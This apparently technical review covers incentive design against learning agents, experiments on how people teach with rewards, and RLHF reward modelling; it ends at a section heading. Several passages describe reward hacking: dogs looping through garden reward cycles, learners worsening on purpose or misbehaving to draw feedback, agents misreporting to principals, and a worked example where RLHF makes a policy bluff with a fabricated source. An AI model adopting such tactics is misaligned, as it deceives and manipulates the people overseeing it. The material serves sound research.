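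A one-step example with invented numbers shows why the resulting reward may be larger than necessary. Suppose a child prefers the park to home by some amount between 0 and 2. The parents guess 1 and offer a reward slightly above 1 for coming home. If the child still goes to the park, the true amount must be above 1, and the parents next guess 1.5. If the child comes home, the parents stop there, although a child whose preference was only 0.3 would have come home for about a third of that reward.

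With many states, the giver can guess the centre of the region of reward functions that remain possible. Each wrong guess then removes at least 1/e of the region's volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is at most

|S| log_b(R_max/δ), with b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58

where |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest reward the agent could have, and δ depends on the margin and the discount factor. For 100 states and R_max/δ = 1,000, the bound is about 1,500 rounds. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, a faster way of guessing needed about 10 on average.

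A giver with no target policy may just want the best behaviour it can get within its budget. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), the same researchers prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They simulated a child who walks from school to the park and stays there. The parents' budget was usually enough to get the child to come home after visiting the park, but rarely enough to get the child to skip the park. The best search method needed fewer than seven rounds on average. The calculations took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20.

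Both papers rely on the strong assumptions that the agent plans optimally, has fixed rewards of its own, and responds to the current incentive without considering how its response will affect later ones. They also assume that the giver observes the agent's whole policy and knows how actions lead to states.

### Learners with no regret

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't jump to the best response. Theorists often describe such an agent by its regret, which compares its earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight:

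Regret = max_i Σ_t r_i(t) − Σ_t r_chosen(t)

Here r_i(t) is what action i would have earned in round t. A learner is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever the other side does, so that its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Many common no-regret algorithms are also mean-based. They add up what each action would have earned in every round so far, and they almost never take an action whose total is clearly behind another's. Formally, if an action's total is behind another's by more than γT, the learner takes it with probability at most γ. Here γ is not the discount factor but a number that shrinks to zero as T grows.

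A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter condition. For any two actions, switching from the first to the second in every round where the learner chose the first would not have increased its total reward by an amount that grows in proportion to T.

Deng and colleagues work out how much an optimiser can get against each kind of learner. They assume the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning an action that some mix of the learner's other actions always matches or beats.

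| Condition | Optimiser's payoff per round in a long game |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | Can guarantee at least V − ε, for any ε > 0 |
| No-swap-regret learner | At most V |
| No-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss | At most V |
| No-regret learner with only two actions | At most V |
| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | More than V in some games |

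The optimiser can secure the guarantee in the first row without knowing the learner's algorithm. It keeps playing its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one for the learner. A no-regret learner must then choose that response in almost every round. The small amount added to 0.1 in the example serves the same purpose as this adjustment.

The optimiser can earn more than V by changing its strategy partway through. In the game that Deng and colleagues use as proof, V is 0. For the first half, the optimiser plays a move under which the learner's middle action would lose the learner 1 per round, and for the second half, a move under which that action would earn the learner 1 per round. A mean-based learner still avoids the action in the second half, because the action's total payoff stays below zero until the game ends. Instead, the learner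 spends most of that half on an action that earns it nothing and earns the optimiser 2 per round. Over the whole game, the optimiser averages close to 1 per round.

Finding the optimiser's best plan is harder. Deng and colleagues show that one can predict a mean-based learner's next action almost entirely from its running totals, so the optimiser's task is to steer those totals. They leave open how to compute the best way to do this in general.

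### Paying first and then stopping

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* that a simple "free-fall" contract is optimal for the giver when the task either succeeds or fails and the worker is a mean-based learner. The contract offers a fixed payment for each success in an initial share of the rounds, then nothing. The theorem holds in the limit of many rounds and assumes the giver knows the number of rounds in advance.

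In the example, the best free-fall contract pays 0.7 for the first seventh of the rounds and nothing after that, so with 700 rounds the giver stops paying after round 100. The table lists the total each kind of effort would have earned the worker by the end of a given round.

| Round | Idling | Moderate effort | High effort | What the worker does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 | High effort until now, then moderate |
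| 101 | 0 | 29.95 | 29.6 | Moderate effort |
| 400 | 0 | 15 | −90 | Moderate effort |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | −210 | The game ends |

During the first 100 rounds, moderate and high effort both earn 0.3 a round, and paying slightly more than 0.7 leads the worker to choose high effort. Once the payments stop, each further round takes 0.4 from the total for high effort and 0.05 from the total for moderate effort. The worker immediately switches to moderate effort rather than idling, because idling has a total of 0 and moderate effort still has 29.95. At 0.05 a round, that lead takes about 600 rounds to disappear. The worker keeps working unpaid because it gives a payment from round 50 the same weight as the lack of one in round 650.

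The giver earns 0.3 in each of 100 rounds and 0.5 in each of 600, for a total of 330. That is about 0.471 a round, compared with 0.45 from the best fixed payment.

The worker ends up no worse off under the free-fall contract than under the best fixed payment. It earns 30 in the first phase and loses 30 in the second, and a fixed payment of 0.1 would also have left it with nothing. The giver pays 70 in total instead of 35 and gets 400 successes instead of 350. Its extra profit of 15 comes from 100 rounds of high effort, which creates a net value of 0.6 a round, compared with 0.45 for moderate effort. The worker is worse off only than one who noticed that the payments had stopped and kept the 30.

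Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a free-fall contract can leave both sides better off. In the games they construct, the best fixed payment buys cheap, inefficient work. Higher payments at the start move the learner to much more productive work, and the two sides share the gain. With n possible actions, the total value can grow by a factor on the order of n, and the worker's own earnings by a factor on the order of log n. The result still holds when the rewards change slightly, so these games are not rare coincidences.

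Free-fall contracts remain optimal for tasks with many possible outcomes if the giver picks one list of payments and only scales the whole list up or down. Without that restriction, other contracts can do better. Guruganesh and colleagues found a case with four actions in which no free-fall contract earns the giver more than 0.753 a round, while another contract that changes over time earns at least 0.764.

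The giver must also know when the relationship will end. In the example, the giver earns less in total from the free-fall contract than from the fixed payment if the work ends before round 400. If the work continues past round 700 and the giver still pays nothing, the worker idles, and the fixed payment becomes the better choice again after round 733. Guruganesh and colleagues prove more generally that, for any percentage advantage, there is a range of possible end dates so wide that no contract, even a randomised one, can guarantee that advantage at every date in the range. For any given range, the giver can still guarantee some small advantage, provided that a changing contract would beat the fixed one if the end date were known.

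### Learners that resist

A no-swap-regret learner would not work unpaid for 600 rounds. The worker in the example has no ordinary regret, because its total of 0 matches that of the best single action. But it would have saved 30 by idling instead of making moderate effort in only those 600 rounds. That saving averages about 0.043 per round over the whole game, and the average does not shrink if both phases grow in proportion. The giver can therefore do no better against a no-swap-regret learner than by offering the fixed payment.

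A worker can earn less by choosing the stricter algorithm. In the games where both sides gain from a free-fall contract, a no-swap-regret learner would get the best fixed contract and earn less. Guruganesh and colleagues contrast this with auctions, where a seller can take the whole surplus from a mean-based buyer. Being predictable can help or hurt the learner, depending on whether the giver's plan creates new value or only moves value from one side to the other.

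In zero-sum games, where there is no new value to create, the advantage becomes small in long games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, consider an optimiser that knows both the game and the learner's update rule. Its total reward satisfies

T·V ≤ reward ≤ T·V + the learner's regret

so the optimiser can gain at most what the learner regrets. They study a broad family of no-regret algorithms with a step size η, which sets how fast the learner adapts. If the learner has poor actions to rule out, an optimiser that never changes its strategy gains an amount on the order of 1/η while the learner finds this out. An optimiser that alternates between strategies can gain on the order of ηT, with high probability in randomly drawn games. A slow learner is thus open to the first kind of loss and a fast learner to the second. With constants set aside, a game of 10,000 rounds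 costs the learner about 1,000 through the first route if η is 0.001, and about 1,000 through the second if η is 0.1. The best compromise, η = 0.01, brings both down to about 100, or 0.01 a round.

A learner can also choose its algorithm with the giver in mind. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) treats the algorithm as a commitment the agent makes without knowing how the principal will act. The paper shows that standard no-regret algorithms are inadequate for this purpose and constructs better ones. The roles in the Stackelberg game are partly switched, because the learner also commits before play begins.

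Adding a second learner can also weaken the giver. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) contains a game in which an optimiser facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value. That value depends on the learners reaching a Nash equilibrium between themselves, which no-regret learning doesn't ensure.

### Givers that have to learn first

Most of these results assume that the optimiser knows all of the learner's payoffs. A giver without that knowledge must experiment, and a learner that is easy to exploit can still be hard to learn about. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against a no-swap-regret learner. One likely reason is that a mean-based learner responds to the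 whole history, so each new experiment has to outweigh all the earlier ones before its effect is visible.

A principal can learn agents' preferences more easily if it can pay them. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal starts with no knowledge of several agents' payoffs and adds payments to those payoffs while the agents learn by any no-regret algorithm. The principal can work out how much each agent prefers one action to another, to within an error ε. The number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the size of the game and in proportion to 1/ε². Unlike policy teaching, this approach doesn't assume that the agent has already found its best policy, but it still assumes that agents respond to payments without trying to mislead the principal.

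### Withholding effort to raise pay

A giver that adjusts its payments to what it observes is also a predictable learner, and a seeker that understands this can exploit it. Suppose the giver in the example doesn't know the worker's costs. It starts by offering 0.1 and plans to raise the offer to 0.2 if the worker idles for ten rounds. At 0.1 the worker earns nothing from moderate effort, so it loses nothing by idling. At 0.2 it earns 0.05 a round. Over 100 rounds, a worker that holds out for the first ten ends with 4.5 instead of 0, while the giver's profit falls from 45 to 36. The closer the giver sets a payment to the worker's costs, the less the worker risks by refusing it.

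Employers have long faced a related problem, the ratchet effect. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) explains that workers are reluctant to show how capable they are if they expect their manager to respond with more work or lower wages. The paper studies whether employing several workers at once can reduce this reluctance. With several workers, the manager has a lasting reason to keep paying a capable one as promised, which makes it safer for the others to reveal their ability.

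The child in the policy-teaching example could use the same tactic. A child who would come home for 0.3 might refuse 1 because the next offer will be 1.5. Zhang and Parkes rule this out by assuming that the agent ignores future incentives. They add in a footnote that a simple teaching rule can still produce the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the budget is large enough. The rule does not guarantee that the incentives will be small, however. They leave strategic agents to future work in their paper on finding the best policy within a budget.

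An agent can also gain from what it knows about the reward-giver. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) considers a principal that cannot see the agent's rewards. An agent that knows how much the principal gains from each action can mislead it and demand extra payment, and the principal cannot prevent this. The paper's method therefore assumes that the agent does not try to learn the principal's rewards. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 model, "learning to lead", that allows for manipulation. In this model, the agent may misreport or produce misleading observations to influence what the principal learns.

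The giver's advantage therefore depends on whether it can commit to an offer. If it could credibly hold its offer at 0.1, the worker would have no reason to idle, but a giver that is still learning the worker's costs has good reason to change its offer.

### Contracts between reinforcement learners

The work on free-fall contracts treats every round as the same small task. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends contracts to tasks with many steps, where an action also changes the state in which the next contract applies. The agent learns a policy for a Markov decision process, and the principal learns a series of contracts to guide it. Payments depend on the outcomes of the agent's actions, whereas the incentive functions in *Learning to Incentivize Others* take actions as input. The difference matters when the principal can see that a task failed but not whether the agent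 tried.

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) applies policy gradients to a principal with several agents. Each contract pays an agent a share of the reward the agent collects, and the agent can refuse a contract whose expected return is negative. A worker with this option would end the free-fall contract if it judged each offer on its current terms, because moderate effort for no pay has an expected return of −0.05. A worker that estimated the offer's value from its average past earnings would still accept.

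Designing a contract is harder when the two sides disagree about what actions lead to. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent have different models of how the environment moves from one state to the next, and the principal has to infer the agent's model to design a suitable contract. This is hard because workers with different beliefs can behave the same way. In the example, a worker who believed that moderate effort succeeded only a quarter of the time would idle at any payment below 0.2, and so would a worker with the correct belief but a cost of 0.1. Given evidence about the true success rate, the first worker might accept a payment of 0.1, but the second would still need 0.2.

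## Experiments with people and animals as reward-givers

A giver that plans a free-fall contract treats reward as something the learner wants to collect. People who teach with praise and scolding may instead treat it as a way to tell the learner which behavior is correct. For example, parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet may hope he concludes that using the toilet is correct, not that it is a good way to get candy. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which view people follow when they teach.

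### Reward as reinforcement and reward as communication

If people use reward as reinforcement, they expect the learner to maximise its return, so they should set rewards that make the desired behaviour pay best. If they use reward as communication, each reward is a comment on one action, and they expect the learner to work out which policy they have in mind. Ho and colleagues call a learner of this second kind action-signalling and model it with Bayes' rule:

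P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*)

Here π* is the policy the teacher wants, h is the history so far, and f_i is the feedback the teacher gave for action a_i in state s_i. The product runs over all past steps.

Suppose such a learner reaches a fork and thinks left and right equally likely to be correct. It expects praise nine times in ten for the correct turn and one time in ten for the wrong one. Being praised once for turning left raises the probability that left is correct from 0.5 to 0.9, and being praised again raises it to about 0.99. Further praise teaches the learner almost nothing, so it has no reason to seek more, unlike a reward-maximising learner, for which each new reward adds to the return.

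In a single-step task, such as pressing a lever once, both kinds of teacher would give the same feedback. Their feedback can differ when a task has several steps and the learner can go back.

### A reward cycle on a small grid

Ho and colleagues used a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house without entering the garden.

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
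| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

The correct route is up, up, right, right. Suppose the teacher gives 1 for every good step and −1 for every bad one, and counts leaving the garden as good. A dog that walks straight home collects 4, and the day ends. But the dog can also turn off the path just before the house and circle back through the garden:

| Step | Up | Up | Right | Down into the garden | Down | Left out of the garden | Total |
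|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The dog is now back at the start with a net reward of 2, and three loops give it more reward than going home. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of steps that returns the learner to an earlier state with a net gain. Each of the teacher's comments was sensible, but together they reward the dog for never finishing.

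Discounting removes the problem in this cycle only if the discount factor is low enough. With a factor of 0.9, looping forever is worth more than going home (4.09 against 3.44). With a factor of 0.5, which gives later rewards less weight, going home is worth more (1.88 against 1.62).

A teacher can break the cycle by penalising each garden step by more than 2, or by rewarding only arrival at the house. Rewarding only arrival would suit a dog that maximises reward, but a dog that treats rewards as signals about its actions would learn nothing about the earlier steps. The teacher can also take back the full reward for a step whenever the dog undoes it, so that the rewards in every loop add up to zero.

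### Whether people create such cycles

*Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho's earlier account of the project, explains why the learners were dogs. Most people know dogs well but are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thinking, so they have little reason to expect a dog to interpret rewards as messages.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each gave feedback on 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog, which together covered every possible move on the grid. The feedback scale ran from −1 (a mild shock) through scolding, nothing and praise to +1 (a few treats). Participants also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to no feedback at all. Ho and colleagues counted a loop as a positive cycle if every step earned a reward or if the participant's answers implied that a dog would prefer its mixture of punishment and reward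 to no feedback. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one positive cycle. The six-step loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20.

The participants taught in different ways. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have earned rewards by pacing back and forth.

One objection is that the scale mixed physical rewards with words, and people may use words as messages regardless of how they think about treats. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, split evenly between physical feedback only and verbal feedback only. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created a cycle, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

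People might also teach one dog over many days differently from 24 dogs they see once. In the next experiment, 37 people each taught a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got. When the dog walked the garden loop on the eighth day, it still earned an average of 0.67. The result was weaker in a longer version with 41 people. After seven days of perfect behaviour, the dog earned 0.19 for the loop, which was not reliably different from zero. People had gradually lowered their rewards for correct steps along the path but kept them positive.

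The strongest test let the dog learn from the feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people taught one of six learning programs for ten days of up to ten steps each. Four programs maximised reward and two were action-signalling. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling programs then reliably entered the house. The reward-maximising programs kept collecting rewards along the way. Simulated teachers that punished detours and gave a large reward at the house taught all six programs within the same ten days, so the task was not too hard.

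Participants had ample opportunity to notice the problem, but Ho and colleagues found no sign that they lowered their rewards for the dogs that exploited them. In the version with dogs that sometimes explored at random, people gave slightly larger rewards to the programs that were best at planning ahead. The third version, in which the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy, had much the same result.

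These experiments are good evidence of how people first approach teaching, because the pattern recurred in several samples and with different learners. They are weaker evidence of what people do after months with a real animal, since a dog may get tired of walking in circles and its owner has more than ten short days to notice the circling. Ho and colleagues point out that dogs and children are good at maximising reward, yet people manage to teach them. They think dogs and children can probably also read praise as a signal, but they did not test this.

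There is much less evidence that other animals teach with rewards. Ho and colleagues note that biologists expected such teaching to be widespread but have found little of it. One proposed reason is that an animal often cannot tell why another has rewarded or punished it. In the laboratory, animals sometimes repeat an irrelevant movement that happened to come just before a reward. A learner that can reason about its teacher's aims is more likely to work out which action the reward was for.

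### Teaching a learner to change direction

A different task produced a different ranking of learners. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, a team that included two researchers from the grid experiments, placed a virtual dog on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started next to the door, and the goal was to teach it to head for the door from every tile. The teacher therefore had to get the dog to move away from the door first and then teach it to do the opposite.

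The study analysed 749 people, each of whom tried to train three dogs in at most 40 steps per dog. Some dogs were Q-learners, which keep an estimate of the future reward that each action in each state will bring. They update it by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

where r is the latest reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, which was 0.9. Other dogs were simplified action-signalling learners that kept the sum or the average of all the feedback for each action. Half the conditions gave participants a live preview of how their feedback would change the dog's estimates.

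| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Dogs trained successfully, without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Action-signalling, sum of feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action-signalling, average of feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with a learner that ignored future rewards and gave most weight to the latest feedback. Chuang and colleagues suggest that people expect such a learner because its response is easy to predict and control. The preview did not reliably change the success rate, though it slightly reduced the number of steps successful teachers needed.

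The action-signalling learners probably did worse because they never discard old feedback. If a teacher has given −1 five times for moving right, a learner that adds up feedback has a total of −5 and needs more than five rewards of 1 to rise above zero. A Q-learner with γ = 0 and an estimate of −1 moves to 0.8 after one reward of 1. The mean-based worker who kept working without pay had the same weakness.

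Both studies found that people struggle to teach learners that plan for future rewards. Their results differed for action-signalling learners, which were easy to teach a fixed route in one study but hard to turn around in the other. With a single simple task, researchers in either study could have mistaken a feature of the task for a general fact about human teachers.

People were also far from ideal teachers. An ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average, while people who succeeded took between 21 and 25. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ideal teacher can give rewards of any size, whereas people could only give rewards between −1 and 1.

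### Feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour

The models in both studies also leave out how human feedback can depend on the learner's current behavior as well as on the action. For example, a teacher may praise a beginner for something that would be disappointing from an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) call such feedback policy-dependent in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

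In one experiment, people recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Some participants got a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green tiles, some an "alright" dog that made a detour around them, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved this way for two rounds. In the third round every dog made the detour, so all participants judged the same first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

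MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage function is a good model of this kind of feedback:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from state s. The advantage therefore measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. These values are invented, but the last column gives the experiment's results.

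| The dog's usual behaviour | V | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the green tiles | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Crosses half the time, detours half the time | 3 | +3 | not tested |
| Makes the detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Takes the shortest permitted route | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

A fixed reward function would give the detour the same reward in every row. The detour's advantage shrinks as the dog improves and eventually becomes negative, so the teacher praises the detour while it is progress and criticises it once the dog can do better.

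The experiment supports part of this account. People gave significantly more positive feedback when the dog had been bad than in either other condition, so they did consider its past behaviour. But under this account, a dog that always makes the detour should get zero feedback for it, whereas people gave clearly negative feedback. The difference between the "alright" and "good" conditions was not reliable. Participants seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the best route as well as with its own past behaviour.

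The longer dog-training experiment by Ho and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Rewards for correct steps fell, but after seven perfect days they still averaged roughly 0.4 on a scale that goes up to 1. If feedback were a pure advantage, they should have fallen to about zero.

### Learning from an advantage

Policy-dependent feedback causes problems for learning methods designed for a teacher with a fixed rule. TAMER, an earlier method, learns to predict a person's immediate feedback for each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. When the person stops praising an action the learner has mastered, TAMER's prediction for that action can fall. MacGlashan and colleagues report that a robot they trained unlearned behavior for this reason.

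Their own method, COACH, uses the person's feedback f in place of the score Ψ in the policy-gradient update. An advantage is a suitable score because it measures an action against the learner's average behaviour. If f is zero for a mastered action, the policy does not change. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum if f equals the advantage on average. They used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. People usually give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, so COACH applies it to earlier actions.

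The guarantee depends on what feedback people give and how the method spreads it over earlier actions. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered teachers who give advantages, teachers who give ordinary rewards and teachers who say whether an action matches the desired policy. They found that COACH can learn poorly with all three and proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with each.

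Praise for improvement might also give a learner that plans ahead a reason to get worse on purpose. Suppose the teacher's expectation V moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the learner's latest performance after each attempt. If the learner gets worse and then recovers fully, the criticism for getting worse exactly cancels the praise for recovering. But if the teacher praises more generously than they criticise, the learner would gain from each relapse. The scripted dogs could not exploit this, and COACH does not plan for it, but a worker who hides their ability before a pay review has a similar reason.

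### How often people give feedback

The learner's behaviour may affect how often people respond as well as what they say. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether a program could get more feedback by misbehaving when its teacher's attention faded.

In one experiment, 79 students trained a TAMER program to play Tetris by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. For 19 students, the program always made the move it rated best. For 30, it made worse moves when the student gave feedback less often. For the other 30, it copied the pattern of worse moves from another student's session, so the pattern did not depend on the student training it.

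Across all participants, the three groups gave feedback about equally often. The programs that always made their best move learned to play better than those in the other two groups. Knox and colleagues then looked only at students who had trained their programs well, because a deliberate bad move stands out only when the program usually plays well. Among these, 10 students whose programs reacted to inattention gave more feedback than 16 whose programs always made their best move, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1).

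Knox and colleagues take this as evidence that misbehaviour can increase feedback, but the evidence is weak. They selected the students by how well training had gone, which the misbehaviour could have affected. With groups of 10 and 16, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. The effect may exist, but the sample is too small to establish it or rule it out.

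More feedback might not have helped. Knox and colleagues suggest that examples of bad moves do little to help a program choose between good ones, and that misbehaviour may have frustrated the teachers and made their feedback worse. The experiment does show that a learner can choose an action for its effect on the teacher, even if the action brings little immediate reward and teaches the learner nothing about the task. However, the researchers programmed this tactic rather than leaving the learner to discover it.

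### Teachers who know that they are training a machine

A giver's behaviour can change simply because the giver knows that someone will learn from their choices. Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in another Tetris experiment. They told 27 students that the program was learning from their feedback and 30 others that they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback equally often, and their programs learned equally well. On both measures, a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one.

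In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), at Washington University in St. Louis, had participants play the ultimatum game. (This Ho is Chien-Ju Ho, not Mark Ho of the dog-training studies.) In the game, one side proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Participants rejected more unfair offers if they knew their responses would train an AI to make proposals. They gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would not meet it themselves.

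The studies' results probably differ because the people in them had different incentives. In Tetris, a good move is good whether or not a program learns from the person's judgement. In the ultimatum game, accepting a low offer is profitable now but teaches the AI that low offers work, so a person who thinks about the AI's future behaviour has a reason to reject them.

When participants returned for another session and learned that their responses would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. Treiman, Ho and Kool interpret this as a habit. A developer who took the responses from either session as people's normal behavior would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers.

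### Teaching people to give the feedback an algorithm expects

COACH adapts the learner to the way people give feedback, while Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) tried adapting people to the learner.

To learn from a person's choice between two clips of behaviour, an algorithm needs a preference model, an assumption about how the person's hidden reward function leads to their choice. The most common model assumes that people compare the clips' partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each clip. Another assumes that they compare regret, how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Both models treat the probability of choosing a clip as a logistic function of the difference between the two clips in partial return or regret.

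The two can disagree even in a simple driving task. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching a goal six moves away. In clip A, the car drives one tile away to collect a coin and then returns. In clip B, it drives two tiles towards the goal.

| | Clip A (coin) | Clip B (towards the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 |
| Best return still available afterwards | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
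| Total | 43 | 44 |
| Regret (the best possible total is 44) | 1 | 0 |

A person who follows partial return chooses clip A about 73% of the time, and a person who follows regret chooses clip B just as often. If the person follows regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm will tend to infer wrongly that the moves in clip B brought more reward than the moves and the coin in clip A.

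Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to bring people's choices into line with the assumed model:

- They displayed the partial return or regret of each clip, which brought choices close to either model. This works only as a demonstration, because someone must already know the reward function to calculate these numbers.
- They trained people to follow a particular model, which also worked well. In a follow-up with a new task, however, people did not follow one of the models they had learned. The researchers suspect fatigue.
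- They changed only the wording of the question. This moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

The researchers aimed to change only how people express what they value, not what they value. Their experiments held the reward signal fixed, so they could compare people's choices with a known standard. Outside such experiments, nobody can observe a person's reward function directly, so a developer who trains labellers and sees their choices change would struggle to tell whether the training had changed only how they answer or also what they want.

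The method matters most for tasks with many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that in most RLHF for language models, people judge single responses, for which the competing preference models make mostly the same predictions.

### A machine that learns how to reward a person

In most of these experiments, a person gave rewards and a machine sought them. In *Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, each side rewarded the other, and the machine taught 34 people to build structures from blocks and 31 to play Tetris. It tried different kinds of reward and favoured those that each person seemed to prefer. Its problem was much like a LIO agent's, but it had no formula for how a human learner would update, so it had to find this out by trial and error.

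The benefit of this adaptation is hard to isolate because beginners improve with practice whatever rewards they get. A clean test would compare them with people who had the same practice and rewards but a teacher that did not adapt. If researchers split 31 people between two such groups, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or more. With a sample that small, researchers can show that a person and a machine can learn from each other's rewards, but they would probably miss a moderate benefit from the machine's adaptation.

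## Reward modelling as a loop between labeller, reward model and policy

A person can comment on every step a virtual dog takes, but nobody can rate everything a large neural network does when it may practise for thousands of hours. RLHF gets round this by using a reward model in place of people most of the time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment.

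The policy's outputs determine what people judge, their judgements shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the policy. An error at any point in this loop can spread to the rest, and whether it shrinks or grows depends largely on where the new judgements come from.

### Fitting the reward model

Most reward models learn from a labeller's choices between two outputs, A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each output has a hidden score r and that

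P(A ≻ B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where A ≻ B means that the labeller prefers A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other. For clips of behaviour, the score is the clip's predicted partial return.

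The reward model learns its scores by minimising

Loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)], summed over all comparisons

If the labeller picks A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the labeller calls it a tie, both are 0.5. When the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, the loss is 0.13 if the labeller picks A and 2.13 if the labeller picks B. Picking B, the less likely choice under the reward model, also makes the gradient on the two scores about seven times as large as picking A does.

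Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers choose at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This limits the loss from any one comparison to about 3, so a single mistake cannot dominate training.

### Training the policy

The policy's objective combines the reward model's score with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning:

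J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, r̂ is the reward model's score and τ is the penalty weight. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference policy's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all answers y

The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model was trained. The reward model's scores for unfamiliar outputs are more likely to be wrong.

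The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r̂(x, y)/τ)

Suppose a model's answer to a question can be vague, correct or a bluff that cites a source that doesn't exist. The penalty weight is 0.5.

| Answer | Reference share | Learned score | e^(score/0.5) | Share × e^(score/0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 8% |
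| Correct | 0.39 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.88 | 38% |
| Bluffing | 0.01 | 3 | 403 | 4.03 | 54% |

The reference policy almost never gave bluffing answers, but the new policy gives them more than half the time. The penalty slows this change but doesn't prevent it, because training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

### How the policy determines what people label

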